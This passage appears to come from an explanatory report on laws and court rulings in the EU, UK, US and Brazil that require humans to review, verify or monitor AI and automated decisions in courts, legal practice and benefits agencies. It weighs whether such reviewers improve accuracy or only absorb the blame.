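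The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes the human role in much more detail. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. It also covers those that help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems in arbitration and mediation. Some tools for narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, and a private law firm's research tool would usually not be on the list.

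The EU AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias by name. An agency or court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties come close to requiring the conditions under which review might work, but they do not require proof that reviewers catch errors.

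These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here.

The AI Act may also not cover the kind of software that has done the most documented harm. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which seems to describe Michigan's wage averaging and the Robodebt calculation. A similar scheme in Europe might fall outside the AI Act but still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated processing of any kind.

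US courts have softer guidance. The National Center for State Courts, which advises them, sorts AI uses into four risk levels. The R Street Institute reproduces these levels.

| Risk | Examples | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Drafting emails, summarising meeting notes | Supervisory oversight |
| Moderate | Drafting opinions, legal research | Active verification of accuracy |
| High | Pretrial risk assessment, sentencing recommendations | Human review and final decision |
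| Unacceptable | Automated decisions about jail, family relations or health | None, because courts should not use AI |

Drafting an opinion is only a moderate risk in this framework, whereas the EU AI Act would probably classify a tool that interprets the law for a judge as high-risk. The European classification seems safer because a judge can easily adopt a finished draft.

Brazil's judicial council also classifies AI uses by risk. According to Ferrari and colleagues, its Resolution 615 of 2025 prohibits some uses, such as predicting from a defendant's personality whether they will reoffend, and requires safeguards for others. Ferrari, a federal judge, served on the council's working group on regulating generative AI. UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts also call for human oversight, but they are not binding.

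### How closely a lawyer must supervise

A dispute over legal fees has recently required English courts to decide how much control a lawyer must keep over work that someone else does. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* explains that the head of commercial litigation at another firm started the claim without a practising certificate. In September 2025 the High Court ruled that supervision by a solicitor did not make this lawful, so staff who ran litigation this way could be committing a crime.

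The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 31 March 2026, in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026). It distinguished the tasks of litigation, such as issuing a claim, from "carrying on" litigation, which means directing, controlling and taking responsibility for those tasks. Unqualified staff may do the tasks if an authorised lawyer keeps responsibility and arranges proper supervision. Solicitors had worked this way since at least the nineteenth century, and the court found no sign that Parliament had meant to stop this.

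The court also rejected the idea that a lawyer must approve every step in advance. Complex or risky matters may need prior approval. For routine work such as simple debt recovery, regular meetings and checks on samples of the work can be enough, as RPC's *Regulatory Pulse* (2026) notes.

The Court of Appeal left the details to regulators. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, published new supervision guidance on 12 June 2026. The new version is 24 pages long, up from nine, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. The court also amended its judgment after publication. Legal Futures reports that the Law Society then revised its own guidance, which had indicated that inadequate supervision could itself make a solicitor guilty of the offence.

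*Mazur* concerned human staff. Datoo notes that the Legal Services Act 2007 does not specify when an AI system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts running part of the litigation. If the system chooses the next step, writes the claim and files it, the named solicitor may not really be in control. Firms may still be tempted to treat software as another supervised assistant and check only a sample of its routine work.

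Sampling can be a good method, but a solicitor might satisfy a supervision rule by checking 30 files and finding no errors. A sample that small can rule out only a very high error rate.

Regulators may not know how well supervision works. The Legal Services Board, which oversees them, reviewed how they handled the issue after the judgment. Solicitors Journal's *Regulators join forces to enhance guidance* reports that the board found some had judged non-compliance minimal, though they possibly had only a limited understanding of how supervision worked in practice. The board told them to collect better data.

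### Someone must verify the output

Rules for lawyers concentrate on checking AI output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory ethics opinion from July 2024, ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts does not necessarily have to read every one if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

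This is a practical approach for work that nobody could realistically check in full. But the earlier test is evidence only about the tool and contracts she used. If the provider changes the model or the new contracts are more complicated, she would need to test the tool again.

In *Ayinde*, a 2025 English case about false citations, the Divisional Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. Mondaq's *Ayinde v Haringey* notes that the duty covers advice to clients as well as documents for a court. Opponents and judges do not normally see that advice, so they cannot catch errors in it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) issued a warning notice on AI misuse on 17 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *SRA AI Warning Notice*, a firm may have to explain what checks, training and supervision it had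 in place before something went wrong.

American courts disagree about whether they need new rules. In November 2023 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that everyone filing a document should certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 and reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. But in late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as the UNC Law Library reports.

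The Fifth Circuit's position is consistent with the R Street Institute's argument that certificate requirements duplicate existing duties. A certificate could still remind a hurried lawyer of those duties when she files. It would be less effective with a lawyer who signs everything without reading it, because she could sign the certificate without reading it too.

SB 574 requires lawyers who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to check its output and correct any errors. It also sets a stricter rule for citations in court filings, whether or not AI was involved. A lawyer responsible for submitting a filing must have "personally verified" every citation in it. Mondaq's article on the law argues that this lawyer cannot rely solely on a colleague's check.

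An earlier draft of SB 574 required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but legislators removed the words "read and", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. A quick database search might now be enough, even though it cannot show whether a case supports the argument. Reading 40 cited cases at eight minutes each would take more than five hours.

Lawyers in California's federal courts may have to read everything they cite. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, warned lawyers to do so in *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche* (2026). The court based its sanctions on existing duties, not on the lawyers' use of AI.

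Neither of SB 574's verification duties directly addresses omissions. A lawyer's general duty of competence covers those, as it did before the law passed. A lawyer who withdraws or corrects a paper within 21 days of receiving formal notice can normally avoid a sanction under this section.

The law also requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI to the court for every document they submit. Practice elsewhere varies. The R Street Institute reports that a federal court in northern Texas requires a statement on the first page of AI-assisted filings, while New York's state court system discourages disclosure requirements. Disclosure may help a judge decide which filings to check, but if most lawyers come to use AI for something, nearly every filing will carry the same statement and it will be of little help.

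### Someone must measure the system in use

The AI Act contains the clearest duty to monitor a system after release. The supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The agency or court using the system must monitor its operation, report serious problems and suspend use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk. The agency or court must also retain any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, though an appeal may take longer.

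The Act does not set a maximum error rate or require a live sample of finished decisions. An agency might therefore monitor only how often the system crashes and learn nothing about wrongful refusals. Among the other rules discussed here, only Brazil's clearly require measurement, through periodic audits of high-risk court systems.

| Requirement | Examples, with dates |
|---|---|
| A person takes part | GDPR Article 22 (applied since 2018), UK Data (Use and Access) Act (2025), SB 574 (from January 2027) |
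| The person controls the outcome | UK Data (Use and Access) Act (2025), *Mazur* (2026), EU AI Act (from December 2027) |
| Someone verifies the output | ABA Opinion 512 (2024), *Ayinde* (2025), Florida's filing rule (2026), *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), SB 574 (from January 2027) |
| Someone measures the system in use | Brazil's Resolution 615 (2025), EU AI Act (from December 2027) |

The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, issued guidance on 18 May 2026 that covers AI tools from the first decision to consider one through to ongoing use. Mondaq's *The BSB Have Released AI Guidance. Should The SRA Follow Suit?* explains that the guidance treats AI as a form of outsourcing, so barristers remain responsible for the result. The sampling that *Mazur* permits could produce an error rate if a firm chose the files at random and recorded what it found, but a firm can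 comply without calculating one.

The table is a selection, and the R Street Institute counts 38 US states where courts or bar associations have some policy on AI. Even so, two things help explain the imbalance. Professional regulators license individuals, so they write duties for individuals. A judge can also confirm in minutes that a cited case does not exist, whereas measuring an error rate takes months of records, which an agency may not want to have.

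### Why require a person who does not improve accuracy?

Suppose an agency's software is wrong in 5% of cases, and decisions are still wrong in 5% of cases after a person reviews them. The agency is paying for a reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy, but there are still several arguments for keeping one.

Accountability is the most common reason for requiring a human decision-maker. A lawyer can lose her licence, and a judge can explain a decision to a higher court. Software can do neither, and a claimant who tries to hold someone responsible for its decision may find that the agency blames the supplier and the supplier blames the data. According to Mayer Brown, the legislator who introduced SB 574 wanted decisions entrusted to arbitrators to be "made by people, not algorithms".

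Another argument is based on the right to be heard. The warehouse worker may want to explain something that the form had no box for, and someone must be able to understand her explanation and act on it. This is a good reason to give her a hearing, or at least a caseworker who reads her reply, but it does not justify having someone sign the decision after seeing only the software's summary.

Keeping a human decision-maker may also protect the independence of courts. Winter lists this as one of three democratic values at risk from AI judging, along with equal treatment and transparency. If one company's model drafted most of a country's rulings, a change to that model could shift thousands of outcomes at once. Judges who decide for themselves make such a shift harder, though their independence also produces the inconsistency seen in asylum cases.

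Finally, people may accept a decision more readily if a person made it. Innovation Origins describes an experiment in which participants rated human judges an average of 4.4 out of 7 for procedural fairness and AI judges slightly below 4. Participants thought an AI proceeding with a hearing and a decision they could interpret was as fair as a human proceeding with neither. Some of the apparent preference for humans may therefore be a preference for being heard and getting an explanation.

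The newer experiments by Chen and colleagues, published in July 2026, tested whether having a human consult an algorithm but make the final decision would close the gap. They covered sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, and varied how thoroughly the human judge reviewed the case.

Overall, people rated the combined procedure just as fair as a purely human one, even when the human did little checking. The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

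The racial difference does not mean that Black Americans are generally more hostile to AI in court. Ferrari and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh in which Black participants rated AI-assisted judging higher on legitimacy and procedural justice than White and Hispanic participants did. Both results can be true because the two studies made different comparisons.

These findings weaken the fairness argument for human review as much as they support it, since participants seem to trust a glance at the file as much as a careful reading. But they were judging decisions in an experiment, and someone who has lost her benefit may care much more about whether anybody read her payslip.

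### Does the required person only absorb the blame?

Datoo compares the lawyer in an automated workflow to a fuse, which is designed to fail when an electrical circuit is under strain but does not control the current. A solicitor may likewise be formally responsible for a claim that software prepared and filed, without the time to check it or the authority to stop it. Datoo thinks clients should recognise when they are asking a professional to take on this role. He wants lawyers to adopt AI, so he is arguing for better oversight rather than less automation.

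The objection is strongest where the person has no control over the workload. Making the supervisor with 40 drafts a day personally responsible gives her no more time. It may even help the manager who set the workload, because he can point to her signature when something goes wrong.

Having a person absorb the blame does have some benefits. A client who loses a case because of a fabricated citation may be able to recover money from the lawyer or the lawyer's insurer. The prospect of paying can also make lawyers more careful. Neither benefit extends easily to agency caseworkers, who will rarely pay for a wrongful refusal. Robodebt's victims, for example, had to bring claims against the government.

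The answer to the objection depends on whether the rules also apply to the people who design the workflow. The AI Act requires the organisation to give its overseers training and authority, and the SRA's warning notice covers firms as well as individual solicitors. California's rules on court filings make a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Benesch's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) highlights this provision for companies that hire outside lawyers. Under it, the supervisor's firm would share the penalty for the drafts she had no time to read. If the penalty is close to the $3,000 median in recent US cases, though, the firm may still find it cheaper to pay than to hire a second supervisor.
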